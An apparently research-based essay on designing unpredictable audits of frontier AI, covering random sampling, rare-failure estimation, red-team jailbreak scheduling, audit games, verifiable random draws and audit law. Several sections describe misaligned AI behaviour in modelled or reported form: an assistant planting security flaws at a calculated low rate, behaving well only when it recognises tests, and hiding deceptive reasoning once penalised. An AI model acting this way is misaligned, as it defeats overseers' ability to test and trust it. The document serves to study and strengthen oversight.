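Random reviews also test the filter. If the filter leaves only eight violations unflagged, 100 random reviews of the unflagged outputs would find two or more only about 3 times in 1,000. If an auditor finds two, the weighted estimate is 192 violations among the unflagged outputs. The auditor should then suspect that someone has learned to avoid the filter, or that there are many more violations than anyone thought.

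Without a minimum level of random review, an auditor who escalates only after a suspicious result may never escalate, as happened in Burnat and Davidson's simulation when the firm reported honestly in the scheduled rounds. Random reviews don't require prior suspicion, so they can produce the first suspicious result.

### Learning where a fixed model fails

Much of the recent research on directing test effort concerns models that don't change while the tester learns about them. Several papers from 2026 propose ways to measure failures too rare for ordinary sampling. In one approach, *importance sampling*, the tester draws outputs from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and weights each failure by how likely the real model is to produce it compared with the altered one. If the real model would produce a particular harmful answer once in a million times and the altered one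 once in a thousand, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This is the same correction as dividing by the probability of selection.

It has the same weakness as a filter, because the altered model may fail in different ways from the real one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that is common among the real model's failures, a few very large weights can dominate the estimate, or the estimate can collapse. In an example from *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), an altered model fails often, in 124 of 1,024 outputs. The paper still uses the weighted estimate only as a cross-check, because any batch of practical size can lack failures that the altered model rarely writes. Its main estimate extrapolates from the altered model's failure rate to the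 real one's. This relies on a different assumption, so a large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. As the model writes its answers, the method shifts more of the sampling budget to unfinished answers that look informative.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict rare failures from a small test. A query that a model normally refuses may occasionally produce a harmful answer, so they measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer shows the behaviour. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

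Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup> of eliciting the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent moves a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be −2.67 for one query in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 1.7 per cent of the time, though no query in the test came close to that rate. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test, so an unusual set of test queries can make the forecast inaccurate.

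They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several versions of Claude from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 per cent of the time. For most of these tests, they read the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the model. An auditor without that access would have to run each query many times to estimate that probability, which takes far more computation.

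The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend a fixed computing budget. Jones and colleagues consider a choice between two models that write test queries, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Sonnet costs ten times as much per query, the budget covers either 50,000 queries from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet. The red team tries a few queries from each model, forecasts the worst query each would find, and spends the budget on the more promising one.

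The forecast picked the better model in 63 per cent of 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the model that was more often better. When the two models' actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79 per cent of the time. The improvement is modest, but it comes mostly where a wrong choice would matter most. The study assumes that users don't adapt to the model and that later queries resemble the test queries. Nothing in the study changes in response to how the red team divides its budget.

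*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies a later step, the order in which a red team should try the techniques it already has. The red team has 30 techniques and can make five attempts to get a model to answer each harmful request. It can rank the techniques by their past success rates, ask a language model which ones suit the request, or learn from the results of earlier requests.

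The paper uses *Thompson sampling*, an adaptive plan with random draws, to learn from results. The red team keeps a range of plausible success rates for each technique, draws one value at random from each range, and tries the techniques in order of the values drawn. A technique with a past success rate of 60 per cent starts with a range averaging 57 per cent. Two failures lower this average to 44 per cent, so the technique usually moves down the order but still gets an occasional chance. The randomness is meant to stop the red team from giving up on a technique too early, not to surprise anyone.

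The table shows how often the red team succeeded against GPT-5.2, with and without LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens conversations for harmful content.

| How the red team ordered its attempts | First attempt | Within five attempts | First attempt, LlamaGuard on | Within five, LlamaGuard on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 36% | 77% | 3% | 19% |
| Past rates and Thompson sampling | 43% | 78% | 5% | 25% |
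| Past rates and a language model's advice | 39% | 79% | 5% | 28% |
| Past rates, advice and feedback | 44% | 80% | 14% | 35% |

Past success rates were a good guide as long as conditions stayed the same. A random order, which made no use of them, succeeded within five attempts for only 19 per cent of requests, while Thompson sampling, starting with no history, succeeded for 64 per cent. A random order is therefore a poor way to find a failure quickly when the auditor has useful records.

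When LlamaGuard was on, the technique with the best record dropped out of the top ten. Success fell from 77 to 19 per cent because LlamaGuard both blocked some techniques and made the old ranking misleading. The final column helps separate these effects. With LlamaGuard still on, better ordering raised success from 19 to 35 per cent, so at least 16 percentage points of the fall came from the old ranking.

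Learning can also reduce success where the old ranking is still correct. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ranking by past success rates alone worked on the first attempt 92 per cent of the time, and adding Thompson sampling lowered this to 86 per cent. The results of Thompson sampling also depended on the order of the requests, with success within five attempts varying by 2 to 8 percentage points.

These experiments count a request as done after the red team's first success, so they don't show how many different weaknesses the team would find or how common failures are in ordinary use.

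The experimenters, not a developer, switched the safeguard on. A developer that learned which techniques an auditor favours could block only those, and the auditor's ranking would then be out of date for the techniques it favoured. The research on fixed models is useful to an auditor who holds a copy of the model and wants to find its failures quickly, but it isn't evidence that the same allocation would work against a strategic developer.

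### When the other side responds

Game theorists have also studied how to follow up clues when the adversary knows the auditor's rule. In Liu and Shen's model, from *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (2026), the auditor first investigates some targets cheaply, for example by interviewing employees, and then conducts full audits. An investigation can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Before choosing where to break the rules, the adversary knows the odds of both steps but not which targets the auditor will draw.

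Liu and Shen prove that, if the decision to audit each target depends only on the clues about that target, the auditor can always audit when a clue appears without doing worse than under any other rule. The auditor then uses the remaining effort to audit some targets with no clue. If the auditor wants a violation to face a full audit with probability q, and an investigation produces a clue about a real violation with probability a, the odds of an audit without a clue should be

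(q − a)/(1 − a).

Suppose the auditor investigates every area, the investigations reveal 40 per cent of violations, and the auditor wants q to be 60 per cent. When an investigation finds no clue, the auditor then audits with probability 0.2/0.6, or one in three. A violator faces an audit 40 per cent of the time because of a clue and another 20 per cent of the time without one.

The saving comes from compliant areas. If investigations raise false alarms in 5 per cent of them, the auditor audits each one with a probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × ⅓, or 37 per cent, instead of 60 per cent. Investigating is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 23 per cent as much as a full audit. Liu and Shen report that in their experiments even a small budget for investigations can raise the auditor's payoff considerably.

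The adversary in this model reacts to the odds of an audit but can't affect the clues. If a developer could prevent every clue, for example by coaching its employees before the interviews, it would face an audit only one time in three. An auditor who only followed up clues would never catch it. The model also caps only the average number of audits, so several clues at once could require more audits than the auditor can carry out.

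When an auditor follows up a suspicious pattern among many applicants, the applicants can overwhelm the auditor by cheating together. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* finds that, under certain assumptions, a rule that responds to everyone's reports does no better than well-chosen fixed odds of being audited. Applicants care only about the odds they will actually face, so announcing those odds could sustain any behaviour that a responsive rule can.

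If the number of audits is fixed, however, the chance of an audit falls as more people claim the higher payment. Take the earlier example, with payments of 1 and 2 and a penalty of 4, and suppose that half of 100 applicants are entitled to the higher payment. A 26 per cent chance of an audit deters false claims. If everyone is honest, there are 50 high claims, and the auditor needs only 13 audits. If everyone claims the higher payment, the same 13 audits cover 13 per cent of the claims. A false claim then earns 2 − 0.13 × 4 = 1.48 on average, more than the honest payment of 1, so cheating is profitable as long as the others cheat too.

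To keep the odds at 26 per cent in that case, the auditor needs capacity for 26 audits, although it normally uses half. Under the paper's rule for a limited budget, the auditor spends the whole budget on claims for the highest payment when more applicants than expected make them. The spare capacity deters such a surge, so the auditor rarely has to use it.

The applicants in this model respond to the auditor, but each is too small to change the overall pattern. That suits benefit claims better than frontier AI, where a single company's reports could change the pattern and alter everyone's odds of being audited. The paper also shows how an auditor can learn good audit odds over many rounds without knowing how many applicants of each type there are. The guaranteed limit on the average loss from not knowing the best odds shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds,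 so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The model assumes that applicants respond to each round's odds without planning ahead, but a developer that expected many audits might behave well in the early ones to lower its odds of being audited later.

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, model a provider that does plan ahead. The provider runs an AI model for paying customers and can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. An auditor reruns some of the queries and takes a fraction of the provider's deposit each time it catches the provider cheating.

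When each penalty takes a fixed percentage of the provider's remaining deposit, each is smaller than the last. At 20 per cent, a deposit of 100 falls to 80 and then to 64, so the first three penalties are 20, 16 and 12.8. The saving from using the cheaper model stays the same, so a deterrence threshold calculated for the first offence can be too low for a provider that intends to keep cheating.

Part of the remedy is to audit more often when the provider looks suspicious. After each round the auditor updates a suspicion score from signals such as unusual wording, changes in response time and disagreement with other providers. The chance of an audit is

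baseline rate + β × suspicion score,

where β sets how strongly the auditor reacts. The baseline is a random floor, since even a provider with a score of zero can face an audit.

Shang and colleagues calculate the lowest baseline that still deters a provider whose relationship with the service has roughly a 95 per cent chance of lasting another round. The baseline must be 0.370 when β = 0, but can be 0.145 when β = 0.5. In this calculation, a provider that always cheats has an average suspicion score of 0.45, so its chance of an audit when β = 0.5 is 0.145 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.37, the same as when β = 0. The whole reduction in audits comes from auditing honest providers less often, as in Liu and Shen's model.

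That figure isn't an estimate for any real service. The calculation sets the provider's deposit at 0.3 times its fee for one query, while Shang and colleagues put real deposits at 1,000 to 10,000 times the fee. Once the deposit reaches about 120 times the fee, the provider has so much to lose that responding to suspicion no longer lowers the baseline. The proof also covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate. In simulations with deliberately weak initial penalties, the gain from cheating at the most profitable constant rate fell from 13.6 to 6.2 per cent of honest earnings under the full system, which also adjusts the penalties and delays the return of deposits.

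The result depends most on whether cheating leaves a trace. If the substitute model matched the original on every signal, the provider's suspicion score wouldn't rise, and it would face an audit 14.5 per cent of the time instead of 37 per cent. In the calculation, the baseline can fall almost to zero at β = 1, so a provider that left no trace would almost never face an audit.

Shang and colleagues argue that a substitute good enough to escape notice usually saves less money. Across nine pairs of Qwen2.5 models, they found that the signal tended to be stronger when the difference in running costs was larger, which supports their argument in the case of ordinary substitutes. Some of the cheaper models were distilled, meaning trained to imitate a larger model, and they still produced a signal. But the tests used templated prompts and didn't include a substitute built to match the original on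 every signal. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how strong the signal would be against such a substitute.

An AI developer often also controls the sources of suspicion, since it keeps the logs and may run the filters. The auditor should then set the random floor based on how likely it would be to find a violation if no clue ever appeared. It can safely lower the floor only to the extent that clues come from sources the developer can't easily influence, such as user complaints or an independent copy of the logs.

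## How can an AI audit be made unpredictable in practice?

Random reviews catch an evasive developer only if the developer can't predict which items the auditor will select. The auditor therefore needs a selection method whose result nobody can predict beforehand and others can check afterwards. The auditor must also examine the selected items without revealing that a test is under way.

### Making a draw that others can check

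The auditor first fixes the list of items and each item's chance of being drawn, and records both with the date and the reasons. If the items are transcripts, the developer should hand over the complete log before the draw. Otherwise it could remove a damaging transcript after learning that the auditor had drawn it.

The random numbers should come at least partly from a source the auditor doesn't control. An auditor who generates them alone can quietly repeat the draw until they like the result. Suppose the auditor in the three-area example redraws once whenever the first result isn't A. The chance of drawing A rises from 61 to 85 per cent, and the chance of drawing B falls from 35 to 14 per cent. An adversary who knows this puts the failure in B, which raises the expected harm from 3.87 to 5.18.

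One outside source is a *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes a fresh random number at fixed times. Public lottery numbers would also work. The auditor can't influence the result if it announces in advance which number it will use and how. But the developer can read the same number and work out the draw, as the firm in Burnat and Davidson's simulation did from the seed.

*Commit-and-reveal* solves this by adding a secret number to the public one. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but in practice nobody can find a second text that matches it. An auditor who publishes the fingerprint of a secret can't change the secret later without being found out.

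In the three-area example, the best odds are 19/31, 11/31 and 1/31, so the auditor can use 31 numbered tickets:

1. The auditor assigns tickets 1 to 19 to A, 20 to 30 to B and 31 to C, and publishes the assignment.
2. On Monday, it uses a random number generator to pick a secret number from 1 to 31, say 23. It adds a long string of random characters and publishes the fingerprint of the two together.
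3. On Tuesday, the beacon produces a public number from 1 to 31, say 17. The auditor adds the two numbers and, because 40 is more than 31, subtracts 31. Ticket 9 means area A.
4. After the examination, the auditor publishes the secret number and the random characters. Anyone can then check the fingerprint and repeat the sum.

On Tuesday the developer knows the 17 but not the 23, so all 31 tickets still seem equally likely to it. There are only 31 possible secret numbers, so without the random characters the developer could calculate all 31 fingerprints and see which one matched.

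A similar method works for a large sample. To draw 500 of 10,000 transcripts, the auditor joins each transcript's number to the secret and public numbers, calculates each combination's fingerprint, and reads the 500 transcripts whose fingerprints come first in alphabetical order. Here the secret must be a long random number, so the developer can't try every possibility.

These checks show that the draw was fair, but not that it stayed secret, since the auditor could have told the developer the number. A regulator could reduce this risk by committing to a second secret number and giving it to the auditor only when the examination is about to start, so that neither the regulator nor the auditor knows the result until then. The rules should also allow only one commitment per audit and treat a refusal to reveal the number as a failed audit. Otherwise, an auditor could publish several fingerprints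 and later reveal the number behind only the one that gave the result it wanted.

Requests for access can also reveal the draw, so it is safer to request access to all three areas at the start and use only what the draw requires. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments in which the developer can't observe or influence the auditor's tests, partly to prevent training to the test.

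### Why not just pick something at random?

People who try to choose randomly have favourite numbers and avoid repeating themselves. Many language models do the same. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of the Llama 3.1 model for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The version trained to follow instructions answered 7 most of the time. The base model, which had not had that training, came much closer to choosing each number equally often.

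When asked for ten numbers, the trained models most often gave sequences without any repeats. Only about 1.5 in 1,000 truly random sequences of this kind have no repeats. A developer could easily exploit an auditor with the same habit, because if the auditor never examines the same area twice in a row, a developer whose area A was just audited can neglect A completely and do harm of 10 without risk.

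West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that knew how likely they were to choose each hiding place. A perfectly random player would escape about 86 per cent of the time. The larger base model escaped 76 per cent of the time, and Meta's trained version only 31 per cent.

Models newer than Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, have similar problems. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a version of matching pennies. In the most unequal game, one player could win eight times the basic prize by matching on one side. As in the earlier example with a prize of 7, this player should still choose each side half the time. When the models reasoned before answering, they chose the side with the large prize in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. In an earlier experiment, 96 per cent of people did so.

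Many of the models had learned the theory. In a sample of replies that Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always calculated the equilibrium odds but then recommended a single choice. The instructions described a one-time game and didn't mention randomising, so no single choice was a mistake in itself. But nearly every copy of a model makes the same choice, so an opponent can discover it by asking another copy.

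In a second task, which had no opponent, Foster told the models to choose one of two options with a stated probability, from 1 to 99 per cent, and otherwise to choose the other. When the probabilities were unequal, the models nearly always chose the likelier option. An AI agent that did the same when given the best probabilities for examining the three areas would always examine A, which is the fixed plan.

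Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number. The table shows how far their choices were from the correct frequencies, in percentage points.

| Model | Given the odds, no tool | Given the odds, with tool | Matching pennies, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 |
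| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

The errors in the middle column are about what chance alone would produce, so the tool fixed the models' inability to follow given odds. It helped several models much less when they had to choose the odds themselves. Gemma 4 asked for a random number in 98 per cent of decisions when the prizes were equal, but in only 7 per cent when its own prize for one side was larger. An opponent who had studied past choices could still earn about 4 to 14 per cent more against four of the models than in equilibrium. Foster found no clear gain against Haiku and Luna.

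Showing the models their earlier choices didn't make their later ones random either. With equal odds, five of the six models switched options in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions. With odds of one in three, Gemma 4 chose the named option exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, whereas independent draws would do so in about 12. A developer who knew of such a quota could tell when the checks for the period were over.

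Foster's results matter for auditors who let AI agents decide which transcripts or areas to examine, although Foster didn't test audits, the companies' largest models or opponents that learn during play. An ordinary computer program should make the random draw and give the agent the result. If the agent also proposes the odds, a person or a solver should check them first, because drawing at random doesn't correct bad odds.

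### Tests that the model can recognise

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Choosing the test cars at random wouldn't have exposed the software, and an AI model that recognises its tests poses the same problem.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an AI coding assistant to show how much this matters. Before testing, a company thinks it equally likely that the assistant is safe or that it has the goal of planting security flaws. The company gives it 1,000 tests and releases it only if none reveals a deliberate flaw. Users then give it 10,000 tasks.

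If a malicious assistant planted flaws at random in 1 per cent of all tasks, it would pass all 1,000 tests less than once in 20,000 attempts, so a clean result would be very reassuring. But a strategic assistant can choose a lower rate. Suppose that it values only the flaws it plants after release and can't tell tests from real tasks. At a rate of p, it passes with probability (1 − p)<sup>1,000</sup> and, if it passes, plants an average of 10,000p flaws in the 10,000 tasks after release. The product of these two, which is the expected number of flaws after release, is largest when p is 1/1,001. At that rate, the assistant passes 37 per cent of the time and plants about ten flaws on average when it does.

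If the number of tests doubled, the assistant would halve its rate of flaws, leaving about five, and would still pass 37 per cent of the time. As with other deterrents, much of the benefit of these tests comes from making the model misbehave less.

The table shows the same model applied to an assistant that can sometimes tell with certainty whether a task is a test or real. The assistant behaves well in any test it recognises and plants a flaw in any real task it recognises.

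| What the assistant recognises | Chance of passing | Flaws after release, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 10 |
| 20% of tests | 37% | 12.5 |
| 99% of tests | 37% | about 1,000 |
| All tests | 100% | 10,000 |
| 1% of real tasks, no tests | 100% | 100 |

Recognising a fifth of the tests helps the assistant only a little, because it still has to be careful in the rest. In the last row, the tests contain no clues, but the assistant can wait for a real task that no test could imitate, such as one involving a payment that it can confirm has gone through. Extra tests don't catch it, because it misbehaves only when it is sure the task is real. In this example, waiting becomes its best strategy once more than about one real task in 1,000 is recognisable as real.

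References to a possible evaluation rose more than tenfold during part of o3's training, but such figures can't be used directly in the table. A model may mention a test without being sure of it, or recognise one without writing that down. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which penalising a model for deceptive reasoning taught it to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour.

An auditor can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks, or by having the company restrict what users can ask so that real use resembles the tests. Neither method removes every clue that the model is being tested. Reviewing a random sample of transcripts from real use avoids this problem because the auditor draws the sample after the model has acted. A model that can predict such reviews also gains less by delaying misbehaviour until release. However, some harm may happen before a reviewer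 finds it, and reviewers can miss flaws that look like honest mistakes.

According to Kovařík and colleagues, it is unproven that companies will always be able to make tests realistic enough, or that tools for reading a model's internal workings will expose deception, as some people expect. They point out that a model might also learn to mislead those tools. They regard the opposing view, that testing will fail altogether against a sufficiently capable model, as unproven too.

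### What standards and laws allow

Financial auditors already have to avoid being predictable. AS 2401, the fraud standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States, gives surprise cash counts and stock checks on unexpected dates as examples of how to do this. The revised international standard, ISA 240, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, requires an element of unpredictability in the type, timing and extent of audit procedures. Neither standard requires random selection, so an auditor can comply by using judgement, which has the weaknesses described above.

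No comparable rule binds AI auditors. The table compares the main arrangements as of late 2026.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the items | Room for surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Financial audit standards | Auditor | Required |
| *Frontier AI Auditing*, level 2 | Auditor, within agreed access | Hidden samples possible |
| *Frontier AI Auditing*, level 4 | Auditor | Unannounced inspections |
| California's 2026 laws | Settled in each voluntary audit | Depends on the agreement |
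| California's November proposals | Licensed verifiers, under state standards | Continuing tests, notice not settled |
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU code of practice, internal assurance | Company decides who provides it | Depends on the company |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluator, within agreed access | No visit to announce, but requests can give the item away |

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely mostly on what the company tells them, at an estimated cost of $300,000 to $600,000. At level 2, they spend months gathering their own evidence and repeat a sample of the company's tests, at an estimated cost of $1 million or more. At level 3, they have authority to examine any system or decision. Only level 4, which is meant to withstand determined deception, includes regular unannounced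 inspections. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and consider level 4 infeasible today.

Auditors can use surprise before level 4. Much of the difficulty of level 4 lies in verifying computer hardware and secure logs, which a secret random draw doesn't require. Level 2 auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative of the rest. If they randomly selected tests to repeat from the company's full list, the draw would justify that assumption for the listed tests, but not for any the company had left out.

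California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Mondaq describes them as the first of their kind in the United States. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029, bars them from checking their own earlier work and makes them keep supporting documents for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors that meet state criteria. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, but a developer that has one may gain some protection in court, since the audit is relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from its model.

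AB 1405 requires an audit report to describe its scope and limitations. Mondaq's list of the required contents does not include how the auditor chose the items. An auditor could voluntarily add the selection odds and the record of the draw, and the ten-year rule would help preserve them.

In November, experts advising Newsom recommended going much further by requiring developers to accept independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn state standards into tests and send unredacted findings to regulators, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. These proposals have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

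The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. Executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed that an outside auditor should check whether their safety controls work and that a board committee should oversee the results. The National Law Review notes that the accord sets no rules on auditors' qualifications, test methods or publication of findings. A company could therefore satisfy the accord even if it had approved every step of the audit in advance.

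The EU's code of practice requires developers to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say the code leaves open who does the checking. They suggest an internal audit team, which could have wide access without sending secrets outside the company. The board usually approves a plan listing the functions to be audited in the coming months, so managers who can see the plan know where to expect checks. The board could instead approve the budget and each function's chance of being audited, and let the auditors make the random selection.

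Evaluators who work inside a company can most easily run surprise audits, because nobody has to arrange a visit. They lose some of that advantage if they need permission to speak to employees, as Apollo Research partly did at OpenAI. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for the same access as the companies' own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. That access would let evaluators start most examinations without a special request.

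### Objections to surprise audits

Companies have good reason to worry about confidentiality, because an auditor who may inspect anything might see model weights, customer data or security plans, and a leak could do more harm than the audit prevents. But the company can arrange most of the protection before the draw. It can vet the auditors, give them monitored computers and agree on penalties for leaks without knowing which item they will examine. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest rooms or computer systems from which auditors can't remove information. Technology that lets both sides keep their secrets during a test is less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that weren't in production.

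Surprise audits can disrupt work, particularly when companies release major models about every 110 days, the figure Gomez and colleagues give. They find that tests of the model itself cause the most friction, because these can delay a release, while reviews of how the company makes decisions cause the least. Randomising audits reduces the warning a developer gets but doesn't require more audits. An auditor can take many surprise samples from stored logs or a saved copy of the model without interrupting engineers. The contract could cap the number of checks per year that need staff, but it shouldn't exempt particular weeks, such as those before a release, because the developer would then know when it was safe to relax its safeguards.

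A company might object that an examination it couldn't prepare for is unfair, so it needs to know the rules and have a way to challenge the findings. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a formal chance to correct factual errors and send disputes over access to an independent mediator. Because a dispute before the examination could give the company time to hide problems, the auditor should be able to secure a copy of the relevant records immediately but open it only if the mediator agrees. A published fingerprint also protects the company, which can use it later to confirm that the auditor drew its name by lot.

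Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because a random draw doesn't make an auditor honest. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how dependent an auditor can be. OpenAI provided the $400,000 of computing credits for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and METR spent them on a model from the same family as those that had carried out the attack. An auditor who fears losing such support might hint at the next target or understate a serious finding.

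One remedy is for companies and governments to pay auditors from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. California's experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that companies can't choose lenient ones. The state could assign them by lottery. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, agrees that companies will shop for the fastest and cheapest auditor if they can, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. But he argues that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods.

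A weighted lottery might preserve some of that competition. The state could plant known flaws in test systems, measure how many each auditor finds, and give those that find more a higher chance of each assignment. Companies still couldn't be sure which auditor they would face. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones, or auditors would learn to find only the planted kind.
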